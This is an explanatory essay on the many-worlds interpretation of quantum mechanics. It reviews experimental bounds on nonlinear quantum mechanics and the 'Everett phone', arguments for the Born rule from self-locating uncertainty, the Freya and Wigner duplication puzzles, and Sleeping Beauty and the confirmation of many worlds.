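An experiment can look for the effect by putting a single particle in superposition and checking whether the two parts of the superposition influence each other. In *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry*, Broz, You and colleagues (2022) used a calcium ion in a superposition of its two lowest states of vibration. The ion's charge is distributed differently in each state. If the ion responded to its own average electric field, the energies of the two states would shift by different amounts, and a measurable phase difference would build up between them.

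Most sources of noise produce the same phase whatever the weights of the two states, but the nonlinear effect depends on those weights. The group therefore compared runs in which the lower state had a weight of 0.2 with runs in which it had a weight of 0.8, letting the ion evolve for 15 milliseconds each time. They estimated ε to be (5 ± 5.4) × 10⁻¹², which is consistent with zero. The experiment did not use a quantum random choice to set the apparatus. The two parts of the superposition stayed coherent and left no separate records, so they were not branches.

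Polkovnikov, Gramolin and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory*, came closer to an Everett phone. They measured qubits in equal superposition and used the resulting string of bits to control a switch. For a 1, the switch connected a 3-volt signal to a voltmeter. For a 0, the switch stayed open, and they checked the meter for a voltage that shouldn't be there. The average over the two branches is 1.5 volts, so Kaplan and Rajendran's theory predicts an extra reading of 1.5ε volts whenever the bit is 0.

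An open switch also leaks a little, which could look like a signal from another branch. The group therefore mixed in bits from an ordinary random-number program. Such a program produces the same bit in both branches, so a 0 in one has no matching 1 in the other, and only the ordinary leak should remain. The computer shuffled 60,000 of these bits with 30,000 from an IBM quantum processor and 10,717 from a nuclear spin in a diamond, and the researchers fixed their analysis before learning which bits came from which source.

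The average reading for a 0 was −0.307 ± 0.020 billionths of a volt with the ordinary bits, −0.316 ± 0.029 with the IBM bits and −0.302 ± 0.047 with the diamond bits. The differences are well within the uncertainties. The result limits the size of ε to less than 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ at 90 per cent confidence, so at most 0.07 billionths of a volt could have come from the other branch.

*An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues, 2024) reports the tightest laboratory bound of this kind, using a powerful radio source instead of a voltage. When a bit from a Rigetti quantum processor was 1, a computer switched the source on and sent its output into an absorber. When the bit was 0, the source stayed off and a detector cooled to about 1.9 degrees above absolute zero monitored the same frequency. The computer matched the timing of the two procedures so that the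 source in one branch was always transmitting while the detector in the other was monitoring.

The predicted power in the listening branch is ε²/4 times the power of the source. The experiment used only 66 bits, including 25 from an ordinary random-number program, and found no excess power. This limits the size of ε to about 1.15 × 10⁻¹² at 90 per cent confidence, which is about forty times tighter than the limit from the voltage experiment. At that limit, a 100-watt source in one branch would produce about 3 × 10⁻²³ watts in the other.

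The researchers also had to avoid learning the individual bits. If they had acted differently after seeing a 0 or a 1, the two branches might have diverged until the source in one no longer lined up with the detector in the other. Kaplan and Rajendran worry that a successful experiment could spoil its own replication, because two versions of a second experimenter, each reacting to a different result from the first experiment, might switch on their equipment at different times. They suggest giving the "source on" branch a small weight, which weakens the signal but leaves most of the quantum state undisturbed.

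### What a signal would tell an agent

Suppose an agent sees 0, leaves the source off, and reads a voltage that appears with quantum bits but never with ordinary ones. Polkovnikov and colleagues point out that if the measurement had caused a collapse, no other branch would be left to produce the voltage. The voltage would therefore be evidence of the other branch, and it would depend on what happens there. Nobody would have to recombine the branches or erase a memory to get this evidence.

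A steady voltage would show only that the other branch contained a working source. To learn about its copy, the agent could choose a code before the split, and the version who saw 1 could then send a message by switching the source on and off. If the message contained a new proof, the agent would be reading a proof worked out in another branch, which Violaris's protocol can't achieve. The wave in that branch would have had to carry out all the reasoning and then affect a voltmeter here. That would make it hard to dismiss as empty, though a defender of Bohmian mechanics could still insist that the branch contained no particles.

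### What the null results leave open

The searches have found no signal. Linear quantum theory predicts this result whether or not branch copies exist, so it is not evidence against them. The experiments limit only the influence of one branch on another, and even that limit depends on the history of the universe.

According to standard cosmology, galaxies grew from quantum fluctuations in the early universe. If none of those fluctuations collapsed, the total quantum state contains a vast number of universes with different galaxies, and in most of them the Earth's current location is empty space. If the branches that resemble ours have a combined weight of 1/N, a laboratory experiment limits only ε/N. Polkovnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their bound assumes the universe evolved mostly classically, which makes N close to 1.

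For a large N, stars provide a better limit. The fields inside a star would excite particles in the branches where that place is empty, and the star would lose energy. Kaplan and Rajendran use what is known about how fast stars lose energy to estimate that ε/N is below about 10⁻¹³. If N were larger than 10¹³, neither kind of search would have detected even an ε of 1. They suggest that quantum mechanics may look linear only because of this dilution.

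Another proposed experiment assumes a universe in which the Earth is common but its inhabitants vary, perhaps because chance quantum events shaped the evolution of life. An agent could build a magnetically shielded room and look inside for the Earth's magnetic field. Most branches would have no shield at that spot, so the field there, averaged over branches, would be nearly as strong as outside, and a fraction ε of that average should appear in the room. An agent that detected it would learn that its copies are rare. The shielding in the Gravity Probe B satellite experiment already limits ε to about 10⁻⁷ in this scenario.

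Gravity could also have its own nonlinearity, with a separate strength. Kaplan and Rajendran knew of no laboratory data that constrained it. To test for it, they suggest moving a heavy mass towards or away from a sensitive accelerometer according to the result of a spin measurement. Experiments have addressed only the extreme case, in which gravity responds solely to the average. In that case, a light probe passing between the two positions of a heavy sphere in superposition would go straight on. Maimone and colleagues report that the probe was deflected in an experiment, which counts against the extreme case if the sphere's superposition doesn't collapse.

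The theory behind these searches may conflict with relativity. Under relativity, observers can disagree about which of two distant events came first, so a theory must give the same final state for either order. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) calculates that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails this requirement for most states, even though its influences never travel faster than light. If this calculation is correct, the searches have been testing a theory that can't be true without changes.

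Other nonlinear theories do not allow an Everett phone. *A Causal Schrödinger-Newton Theory that Conserves Energy and Momentum* (Miki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends a model in which gravity at each place responds to the average position of matter, given the measurement results in that place's past light cone. An agent who saw 0 and one who saw 1 have different results in their pasts, so the gravity each feels depends only on its own branch. Experimenters could confirm this kind of nonlinearity without either version of the agent learning anything about the other.

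## How should an agent divide its belief among its copies?

Suppose an agent is convinced that its branch copies exist and knows the total quantum state exactly. It has just measured a qubit with Born weights of ⅓ for 0 and ⅔ for 1, but hasn't seen the result. There are now two versions of the agent, and each can hold a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about which version it is. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) argues that in a quantum universe nearly all our beliefs are self-locating, except those about fundamental physics.

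An agent that treats its versions equally gives each result a probability of ½, while one that follows the Born rule gives them ⅓ and ⅔. The total state contains both versions either way, so the agent can't work out which probabilities to use just by knowing more about the state.

### What the agent can be unsure about

Before the measurement, the agent knows that both results will occur, so it has nothing to be unsure about. In 1998 the physicist Lev Vaidman proposed a thought experiment in which the agent does become unsure. The agent takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep before learning the result, and assistants carry it to room 0 or room 1 depending on that result. The rooms look the same from the inside. Each version wakes up knowing the full quantum state but not which room it is in, and can sensibly bet on the answer.

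David Albert objected that this uncertainty "comes too late, if it comes at all", a remark quoted in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019). People use probabilities to make decisions before an experiment, when the agent is still certain that both results will occur. *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability in the many-worlds interpretation* (McQueen and Vaidman, 2018) replies that the agent's successors will collect the winnings, so the agent should place the bets they would want. If each waking version gives room 1 a probability of ⅔, it will be glad that the agent paid 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on result 1. The philosopher Paul Tappenden argues that nobody has to take the pill, because the possibility of such a waking version gives the agent enough reason to bet this way.

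### Why counting branches goes wrong

The case for dividing belief equally among copies comes from ordinary duplication. In a story by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr Evil is on his moon base when he learns that someone on Earth has built a perfect duplicate of him in a perfect replica of the base. Under Elga's principle of indifference, he should assign probability ½ to being on the moon and ½ to being on Earth, because both men have exactly the same experiences.

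The principle also gives ½ each when applied to the two branches. Now suppose that a machine in another building measures a fresh qubit with equal weights, but only if the agent's result was 1. The heavier branch then splits in two, which makes three branches with a weight of ⅓ each. Counting them gives the result 0 a probability of ⅓ instead of ½, although nothing has happened to the agent, its qubit or the display that shows the result.

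The new figure matches the Born rule only by coincidence. If the machine measures two fresh qubits, the heavier branch splits into four, and the probability of 0 falls to ⅕. If it instead measures one qubit, and only after result 0, the probability of 0 rises to ⅔.

These jumps can cost the agent money. Before the machine runs, the agent would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on result 0. Afterwards it would sell the same ticket for 34 cents, leaving it 16 cents poorer in all three branches. It could avoid the loss by counting the branches that will exist when the bet pays out, but then it would have to foresee every split, and real branches have no definite number.

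Branch counting also makes wrong predictions. If an agent measures 900 such qubits and each measurement splits every branch in two, most branches will contain about 450 zeros. The Born rule predicts about 300, and laboratory frequencies follow it. Vaidman (2025) writes in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected many worlds because he thought it implied equal probabilities.

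### From irrelevant splits to Born weights

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, use this problem to argue for the Born rule. They propose that an agent's belief about what a detector shows should depend only on the reduced state of the agent and that detector. They call this the epistemic separability principle.

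Their proof compares two ways of wiring up the same experiment. The version here replaces their displays of card suits with a red lamp and a blue lamp. The agent, Alice, hasn't seen the result or the lamps, and her physical state is the same in every branch. A further measurement splits result 1 into two equal parts, so each column below has a weight of ⅓.

| | Result 0 | Result 1, part one | Result 1, part two |
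|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring A | Both lamps off | Only red on | Only blue on |
| Wiring B | Both lamps on | Both lamps off | Both lamps off |

1. The red lamp is on with a weight of ⅓ under both wirings, so the reduced state of Alice and the red lamp is the same. By the principle, "red is on" has the same probability in A as in B.
2. In B, the red lamp is on exactly when the result is 0, so "red is on" has the same probability as "the result is 0".
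3. The reduced state of Alice and the result display is the same under both wirings, so "the result is 0" has the same probability in B as in A.

Therefore, in wiring A, "red is on" is as probable as "the result is 0". The same steps work for the blue lamp. The three columns of A are equally probable and cover every case, so each has a probability of ⅓. Result 0 gets ⅓ and result 1 gets ⅔. Removing the lamps does not change the state of Alice and the result display, so these probabilities also hold for the plain measurement.

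Sebens and Carroll regard their principle as well motivated but not beyond doubt, and call the derivation provisional. The principle also needs a restriction for cases where someone builds a duplicate of Alice elsewhere. She can't ignore the duplicate, because she might be the duplicate herself.

McQueen and Vaidman reach the same numbers from symmetry and locality. They imagine a particle spread equally over three distant places on a circle, with a detector and a sleeping person at each. If a detector finds the particle, the sleeper beside it is moved to an identical-looking room. Each world has exactly one moved sleeper, and the three places are physically alike, so each sleeper should assign a probability of ⅓ to having been moved.

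Next, the experimenters combine the two waves that were heading for Bob and Charlie into one and send it to a fourth place, where Daniel is asleep. There are now two worlds, one with weight ⅓ in which Alex has moved and one with weight ⅔ in which Daniel has. Nothing has changed where Alex is, and McQueen and Vaidman assume that what happens in a region depends only on the quantum state there and in its immediate surroundings. Alex's probability therefore stays at ⅓, which leaves ⅔ for Daniel. Counting worlds would instead give Alex a probability of ½. McQueen and Vaidman compare this to being dropped blindfolded at a random point in America and giving every state the same probability, whatever its size.

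In both arguments, the probability of a branch equals the total probability of the branches it splits into. *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?* (2022) suggests that assuming this directly, together with symmetry, is enough to make the Born rule plausible. Everett used a similar condition to define branch weights, and the newer arguments are meant to explain why an agent should also treat those weights as probabilities.

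### Choosing instead of believing

David Deutsch in 1999, and later the philosopher David Wallace, tried to derive the Born rule from how a rational agent makes choices. Before the measurement, the agent chooses between bets that its successors will collect. Wallace lists conditions that rational preferences should meet, including that the agent should not care about branching for its own sake. He proves that an agent meeting all of them must value a bet by its average payoff, weighted by the Born weights. If result 0 has a Born weight of 1/3, a ticket that pays $3 on that result is worth $1.

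This approach avoids having to say what the agent is uncertain about. But someone could care equally about each successor, however small its weight, and this would be odd but not obviously irrational. Wallace argues that such a person's preferences would be inconsistent over time, since they would change whenever a branch split. Sebens and Carroll reject this argument, because ordinary duplication can also change an agent's probabilities without the agent making a mistake.

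Vaidman finds that some of Wallace's conditions go beyond unitary quantum mechanics. He says the same of his own approach, because unitary evolution is also compatible with giving every world the same probability. The derivations show that the Born rule follows from reasonable assumptions, but an agent can reject those assumptions without getting the physics wrong.

### Are there two observers yet?

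In the state that Sebens and Carroll use, Alice has not yet interacted with the result, so the total state has the form

|Alice⟩(√⅓|result 0⟩ + √⅔|result 1⟩).

Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty in the Universal Wave Function?*, asks why we should say that this state contains two Alices rather than one who hasn't interacted with the result and so has no uncertainty about where she is. Sebens and Carroll assume that the whole world branches whenever any part of it does, so they accept that events in the Andromeda galaxy make people on Earth branch all the time.

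McQueen and Vaidman side with Kent on this point. They imagine a student who measures a spin, writes the result in a notebook and leaves it closed on a professor's desk. If the professor's state is the same in both terms of the superposition, one professor belongs to both worlds and has no location to be unsure about. If the student turns the notebook to a different angle depending on the result, there are two professors, but each could work out the result from the angle if they knew the quantum state, so their uncertainty is only ignorance of the physics. If the student gently rotates the entire building instead, the two professors can't tell which they are, even if they know the whole state. Vaidman's sleeping pill has the same effect.

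This correction invalidates the lamp proof. Suppose Alice wakes in room 0 or room 1, depending on the result. The red lamp is on only when she is in room 1 in wiring A, and only when she is in room 0 in wiring B. The joint state of Alice and the lamp now differs between the wirings, so the separability principle no longer applies. McQueen and Vaidman say Kent's objection doesn't apply to their proof because their sleepers are in different rooms.

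They also question whether the principle fits Sebens and Carroll's picture of branching. If an event in Andromeda can turn Alice into several observers, it seems that distant events should also be able to affect her beliefs about which observer she is. Friederich and Dawid, in *Self-Locating Beliefs Won't Move Everett's Mountain*, likewise find the principle implausible given the assumption used to motivate it.

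Gao (2025) also objects to McQueen and Vaidman's derivation, arguing that it relies both on an observer who has branched and on a reduced state that presupposes an observer who hasn't. Kent's question at least has a practical answer if the agent is a program. An operator can load the program onto one of two identical computers depending on the result, so that the two versions are in different places before either learns anything.

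### Does any rule bind the agent?

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) argues that even if there are clearly two agents in two rooms, no rule can oblige them to divide their belief in a particular way. People who wake up and wonder what time it is can base their probabilities on what they know about the process that determined how long they slept. But no process puts an agent in room 0 rather than room 1. The experiment creates a version of the agent in each room, and there is no further fact about where "the" agent went.

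Adlam applies this to arguments from symmetry. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor without aiming, every angle is equally likely. Aiming at the cracks changes the probabilities, even though the needle and the floor are just as symmetrical. The probabilities therefore depend on the symmetry of the process that selects the result. Alex, Bob and Charlie are arranged symmetrically, but nothing in the arrangement selects which of them a given observer will be.

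Betting doesn't settle the matter either, because different goals lead to different bets. Adlam adapts an example of Albert's in which five copies of a person receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and then different amounts of food, so that their masses become proportional to their numbers. Each copy must bet on which number it has before learning anything about its mass. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of the five. If they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, they should bet on 10, since that copy has 10/18 of the total mass.

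In general, suppose the copies give weight cᵢ to the winnings of copy i. The best strategy is then to bet as though the probability of being copy i were

pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The probabilities follow from the agent's goal alone, without any experiment. For Adlam, they only measure how much the agent cares about each copy. In the qubit case, an agent who cares about its successors in proportion to their Born weights should use those weights as its probabilities, and one who cares about them equally should use equal probabilities.

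An earlier paper by McQueen and Vaidman contains a possible reply to Adlam. They treat self-location probabilities as physically testable, since an agent can repeat an experiment many times and compare its records with the Born rule. If they are right, locality applies to these probabilities as it does to other physical matters. Adlam denies that such a test is possible, because it would require following the same agent from one run to the next, and in pure self-location that agent can be identified only as "me". It is a separate question whether such records can also confirm that other branches exist.

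Vaidman returns to the subject in light of Adlam's paper and blames the confusion on an overly abstract idea of the self. He wants to define an agent by its physical state and location, and its probability by the price it would pay for a bet. In his example, two versions of Captain Kirk arrive on a planet with their eyes closed, one in green on the left and one in blue on the right. An outsider who can see the colours could cheat them, so each Kirk secretly chooses a colour to bet on. Vaidman thinks each should pay 50 cents for a chance to win $1. This gives the probability a clear practical meaning, but it doesn't answer Adlam, because a Kirk who cared more about the one in blue could reasonably pay more to bet on blue.

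McQueen also challenged Adlam with the case of an agent that has 1,000 possible selves. If the agent knows that none of them is a simulation, it can be certain that it isn't one, so it seems that it should be almost certain if exactly one of them is. Adlam replies that the certainty in the first case is about which experiences a simulation can have, and that this changes completely once even one simulation has the same experiences as the agent. The reply is consistent, but it means that an agent could reasonably bet everything on being the one simulation in a thousand, which many people will find harder to accept than a principle of indifference.

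The two sides disagree about whether "which one am I?" is a question about something that happens. If it is, locality favours Born weights, but an agent can adopt them even if it isn't, because the agent doesn't want irrelevant splits to change its bets. That is a good practical reason, and Adlam's argument doesn't rule it out.

### Freya, Wigner and a fair coin

Duplicates in one world raise the same problem without quantum mechanics. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2025; published in *Quantum*, June 2026) describes an experiment with two people called Freya and Wigner. A machine copies the sleeping pair N times and places each pair in its own laboratory. A fair coin is tossed in each laboratory. If it lands heads, the machine duplicates that laboratory's Freya again, but not its Wigner. Everyone then wakes up and must say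 how likely it is that the coin in their laboratory landed heads.

With 1,000 laboratories, about 500 coins land heads. There are then about 1,000 Freyas whose coin landed heads and 500 whose coin landed tails, but about 500 Wigners for each outcome. If everyone assigns probabilities by counting the people they might be, each Freya gives heads a probability of ⅔ and each Wigner gives it ½.

Suppose a ticket costs 66 cents and pays $1 on heads. If every Freya buys one, 1,000 of them gain 34 cents and 500 lose 66 cents, for a total gain of $10. If every Wigner buys one, they lose $160 in total. The ticket is therefore good for the Freyas and bad for the Wigners, even though they are betting on the same coins.

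Now suppose each Freya learns the number of her laboratory before the toss. All the laboratories follow the same procedure, so the number seems irrelevant. If it doesn't change her probability, a Freya in laboratory 7 still gives heads a probability of ⅔. But the other laboratories no longer matter to her, so she should give the same answer if hers is the only one. In general, she should multiply the probability of each result by the number of copies she will have if it occurs, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

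With one laboratory, Freya and Wigner are looking at the same coin with the same information, and they disagree. If heads produces 99 Freyas instead of two, she is 99 per cent sure of heads and he still says ½. Jones and Müller conclude that three plausible assumptions can't all be true:

- An agent should give equal probability to being each of its identical copies.
- An agent's predictions shouldn't change when it learns which copy it is, if every copy faces the same procedure.
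- If one agent knows that another with the same information and theory is nearly sure of something, it should be nearly sure of it too.

Jones and Müller suggest that the disagreement looks less paradoxical if each agent asks, "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" Freya and Wigner can then answer differently without either being wrong about the coin.

In the single laboratory, by contrast, Adlam would say that both people should answer ½, because heads and tails belong to two possible worlds and an ordinary physical process decides between them. Freya can then divide the probability of heads between her two copies as she likes. Other philosophers think that a hypothesis becomes more likely if it implies that more observers like oneself exist. This disagreement is the dispute between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

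As with Adlam's five copies, the best bet in the single laboratory depends on the goal. At 66 cents a ticket, the Freyas together gain an average of 1 cent per run, because heads pays two of them. But if we first average the winnings among the Freyas in each run, the mean across runs is a loss of 16 cents. So a Freya should buy the ticket if she cares about the total, but not if she cares about the average.

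### Restriction A

A joint probability distribution gives a probability to every combination of observations a group of agents might make. In the single laboratory, Freya and Wigner always see the same result, so any joint distribution must give heads the same probability for both. It therefore cannot give ⅔ for her and ½ for him.

Jones and Müller call this kind of failure Restriction A. It occurs when a theory can't give a joint probability distribution for all the agents' observations in some experiments, and it can arise even with only one agent. For example, classical physics can describe every copy of Freya and everything each copy will see, but it gives no probability for the answer if she asks, before being copied, "What will I see?"

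They argue that the same restriction underlies the puzzles about Wigner's friend. If the outside controller can reverse the friend's measurement and then make an incompatible one, quantum theory may have no joint distribution for what everyone observed, given the locality and free-choice assumptions of the Local Friendliness theorem. Reversal also prevents anyone from collecting all the results. Otherwise, an outsider could record every observation, repeat the experiment, and obtain the joint distribution by counting.

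The other example comes from cosmology. In a universe that is large enough or lasts long enough, random motions of particles will occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. Suppose one Freya evolved on Earth and a vast number of Boltzmann brains are having exactly her present experiences. If the Freya on Earth points a telescope at the sky, she will see the usual microwave background, while any Boltzmann brains that survive long enough to have the next experience will see disordered thermal radiation.

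Cosmologists often reject theories that predict such a universe, because Freya would then almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain and should expect to see a sky unlike the one we observe. Jones and Müller point out that this inference needs a rule for turning the fraction of Freyas who are Boltzmann brains into a probability for what she will see next, and the cosmological theory doesn't contain one. Adlam would let Freya ignore the Boltzmann brains when she bets, since most of them will vanish before they could use any winnings.

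### How far the analogy with branching goes

For both kinds of copy, an account of what every version sees doesn't settle what a given agent should expect to see. But the two kinds differ in important ways.

In quantum theory, the friend can use the Born rule to calculate a probability for each result before any reversal. Classical physics has no comparable rule for Freya, as Jones and Müller acknowledge, so she has to bring one in from philosophy.

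In the single laboratory, Freya can also restore the joint distribution by changing her rule and keeping to ½ for heads, so that she and Wigner agree. But when an experiment with quantum friends violates a Local Friendliness inequality, no joint distribution can fit the results, whatever the friends believe, unless one of the theorem's other assumptions is false. Jones and Müller note that their classical examples can't reproduce such a violation, and they regard the quantum case as an especially strong form of the restriction.

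Counting copies and using Born weights can give different answers when branching and duplication occur together. Suppose a measurement replaces Freya's coin, and the Born rule gives the heads and tails branches a weight of ½ each. The heads branch contains two Freyas and the tails branch contains one. If Freya divides the weight of the heads branch between her duplicates, her credence in heads stays at ½. If she gives each duplicate the full weight of its branch and then rescales, it rises to ⅔. Born weights alone don't determine which she should do, so an agent that knows how to divide its belief among branches still needs a rule for duplicates.

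Experimenters could try the classical version much sooner than the quantum one. Jones and Müller cite an estimate that a human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer would take centuries to have a thought that takes a person one second. Duplicating or merging about ten copies on ordinary computers would make the program not much more than a hundred times slower.

### Copying and merging at will

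In another of Jones and Müller's experiments, Freya becomes two duplicates. One wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. The machine then erases their memories of the rooms and merges them into one Freya. She is much like the friend after Deutsch's test, except that both of her versions existed in the same world, where anyone could have met them. It is unclear what it would mean for her to say afterwards, "I was in the blue room."

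Merging causes more trouble if an agent can choose when to do it. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a program that buys a lottery ticket with odds of a billion to one against winning. The program pauses during the draw. If the ticket wins, an operator runs a trillion copies for ten seconds, long enough for them to enjoy the news, and then merges them into one. If the ticket loses, the program resumes as a single copy.

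By Freya's rule, the trillion copies change the odds from a billion to one against winning to a thousand to one in favour, so the program should be almost sure it will wake up as a winner. But after the merger there is only one copy whether it won or lost, and the odds are again a billion to one against.

Yudkowsky considers three ways to respond, all of them uncomfortable:

- The program really can make itself experience winning by arranging to be copied.
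- It should expect to have won just after the draw and to have lost a little later, even though every copy that sees a win can expect to remain a winner.
- It has no special reason to expect its own future experiences rather than someone else's.

If a quantum measurement decides the lottery, Born weights suggest another answer. Copying leaves the winning branch's weight at one in a billion, because nothing anyone does inside a branch can change its weight. If the program divides that weight among the duplicates in the branch, its chance of finding itself a winner stays at one in a billion. If it gives every duplicate the full weight, the odds are again a thousand to one.

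Dividing a branch's weight among the copies in it doesn't help when all the copying happens inside that branch. Suppose Freya wakes as two duplicates, and the operator then runs the one in the blue room on 999 identical computers before merging them again. If she divides the weight equally among all the copies, her probability of being in the blue room goes from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent and back to 50.

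She could keep it at ½ by dividing only the weight of the version being copied each time. But then her probabilities depend on how the copies were made. If an operator turns one program into three at once, each copy gets ⅓. If the operator makes two copies and then copies one of them, the three get ½, ¼ and ¼. The computers may end up in the same physical state in both cases, so a copy couldn't learn its weight by examining all three. A branch's Born weight, by contrast, depends only on the present quantum state, so an agent that knows this state doesn't need to know the order in which the branches split.

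## Is anything an agent sees evidence that its copies exist?

An agent may know what probability to assign to being each of its branch copies, if it has any, and still doubt that they exist. Suppose it is undecided between two theories. In the chance theory, a measurement has one result, which occurs at random with its Born probability. In the many-worlds theory, every result occurs, each in a branch whose weight equals that probability. The agent measures a qubit with a weight of 0.9 for result 0 and 0.1 for result 1, and looks at the result.

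By Bayes' rule, the agent should multiply its odds on many worlds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its evidence under many worlds divided by its probability under the chance theory. The ratio is easy to calculate once the agent has decided what its evidence is and whether containing more observers should make a theory more probable.

### One measurement, three rules

The agent could describe its evidence as "some copy of me sees this result". Under many worlds, this has probability 1 for either result. Under the chance theory, it has probability 0.9 for result 0 and 0.1 for result 1. The evidence therefore favours many worlds by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, after a 0, and by a factor of 10 after a 1. An agent that started with 50 per cent confidence in many worlds would end at 53 per cent after a 0 and 91 per cent after a 1, so its confidence would rise whichever result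 it saw.

Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, calls this policy Naive Conditionalization and rejects it for that reason. The philosopher Darren Bradley remarked that it would have given the ancients overwhelming evidence for many worlds if they had thought of the idea and watched the weather. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, quotes this and adds that a low starting credence in many worlds would do little to prevent it. Decoherence acts within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, so branching is everywhere, and the agent's starting credence would have to be well below 10⁻²⁰ to resist the effect.

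The policy goes wrong because it takes into account only that somebody sees 1, and ignores that the agent itself does. If the agent uses Born weights as its probabilities for being each version, "I see 1" has probability 0.1 under both theories, and "I see 0" has probability 0.9 under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whichever result the agent sees, so its odds between the theories don't change.

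Someone might also hold that a theory becomes more probable the more observers it contains. After the measurement, many worlds contains two versions of the agent and the chance theory contains one, so the odds on many worlds double before anyone looks at the result. If the agent then thinks it is equally likely to be either version, many worlds gives result 1 a probability of ½, five times the 0.1 that the chance theory gives it. Seeing result 1 therefore multiplies the odds on many worlds by another 5, for a total factor of 2 × 5 = 10. But if the agent counts observers by Born weight, the two versions add up to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 observer, and many worlds gains nothing at either stage.

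The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two main ways of reasoning about observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were a random draw from the observers in its world. Under the self-indication assumption, it also treats its own existence as evidence for theories with more observers, in proportion to their number. The table gives the total likelihood ratio in favour of many worlds under each assumption.

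| Rule | Before looking | After seeing 0 | After seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some copy sees this result" | 1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| "I see this result", by Born weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-sampling, each version equal | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Self-indication, each version equal | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Self-indication, by Born weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting every version equally makes the self-indication assumption very powerful. Each measurement doubles the number of versions, so twenty unread results would turn odds of a million to one against many worlds into roughly even odds. In *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, Adlam (2015) reports Christopher Meacham's general form of this objection, which is that when the number of copies grows over time, such a rule eventually makes an agent certain of a theory it at first found almost unbelievable.

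### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers test these assumptions on a puzzle that needs no quantum mechanics. Sean Carroll's blog post *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) calls it a classic example of self-locating uncertainty. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

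"Halfers" answer ½, because Beauty always knew that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer ⅓. In Adam Elga's argument for ⅓, which Wilson sets out, the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they need the result only on Tuesday morning. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, a fair toss is still to come, and she should give heads a probability of ½. So before she learns the day, "Monday and heads" is as probable as "Monday and tails". "Monday and tails" is also as probable as "Tuesday and tails", because she can't tell those two wakings apart. The three possibilities therefore each have a probability of ⅓.

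If Beauty is a halfer who gives ¼ to each of the tails wakings, she has to raise her probability for heads to ⅔ when she learns that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. This is a problem for her view. If we treat her wakings as the observers, the self-sampling assumption gives heads a probability of ½ and the self-indication assumption gives it ⅓.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the single waking after heads resembles the chance theory, and the two wakings after tails resemble many worlds. If Beauty should assign heads a probability of ⅓, it seems that every measurement should count as evidence for many worlds over the chance theory.

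In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, Peter Lewis (2006) argued that Everettians, the supporters of many worlds, have to be halfers about Sleeping Beauty. Before an agent measures a qubit with equal weights, Everettians want the agent to give each result a probability of ½, although both will occur. Beauty's experience after tails branches in the same way, because each waking continues her Sunday life but on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday's. Lewis concluded that she should treat tails as if it would give her a single waking, with a second coin deciding the day. She would then expect one waking after either heads or tails, and would have no reason to move from ½. If Everettians reject this reasoning for Beauty, they also lose their probabilities before a measurement, and with them the Born rule.

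Papineau and Durà-Vilà replied that an Everettian can consistently be a thirder. As Wilson reports their case, the qubit leads to two branches of reality, while Beauty's two wakings lie in one branch. Lewis defended the parallel in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008), and Papineau and Durà-Vilà answered in *Reply to Lewis* that he underestimates how much metaphysics matters to rational credences. Daniel Peterson also looked for differences between the cases in *Qeauty and the Books* (2009). Wilson reads him as suggesting that identity or causation links Beauty's two wakings but not agents in different branches. Wilson finds both explanations incomplete because neither shows why the difference should affect Beauty's credence in heads.

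Born weight is a clearer difference. Beauty's Tuesday waking doesn't reduce the weight of her Monday one, but when a branch splits, the new branches share its weight. Lewis noticed that Beauty's case has nothing like amplitude and set this aside because it doesn't affect whether an agent can have probabilities before the split. But it matters when the agent compares theories. An agent that counts observers by weight can answer ⅓ for Beauty, who has two full wakings after tails, and still give many worlds no extra credence for branching.

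Bradley accepts Lewis's parallel and defends the halfer answer. He treats an observation as a sample, so the agent's full evidence is "I learned this result by a random method". For a qubit with equal weights, that evidence has probability ½ under both theories, so it favours neither. Wilson agrees about the qubit but finds a gap in the proof, because Bradley shows only that the sampling can't be certain to produce both results, and it could still produce one of them 99 per cent of the time. Wilson closes this gap by appealing to the physical symmetry between branches of equal weight, which avoids the conflict between Elga's principle of indifference and the Born rule.

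For Beauty, however, Wilson still answers ⅓. On Sunday she knows that chance will decide the toss and has no inside information about it. When she wakes, it may be Tuesday, which would mean the coin landed tails, so she can no longer simply adopt the coin's chance as her credence. No chance process decides whether many worlds is true, so an agent that measures a qubit loses no comparable information.

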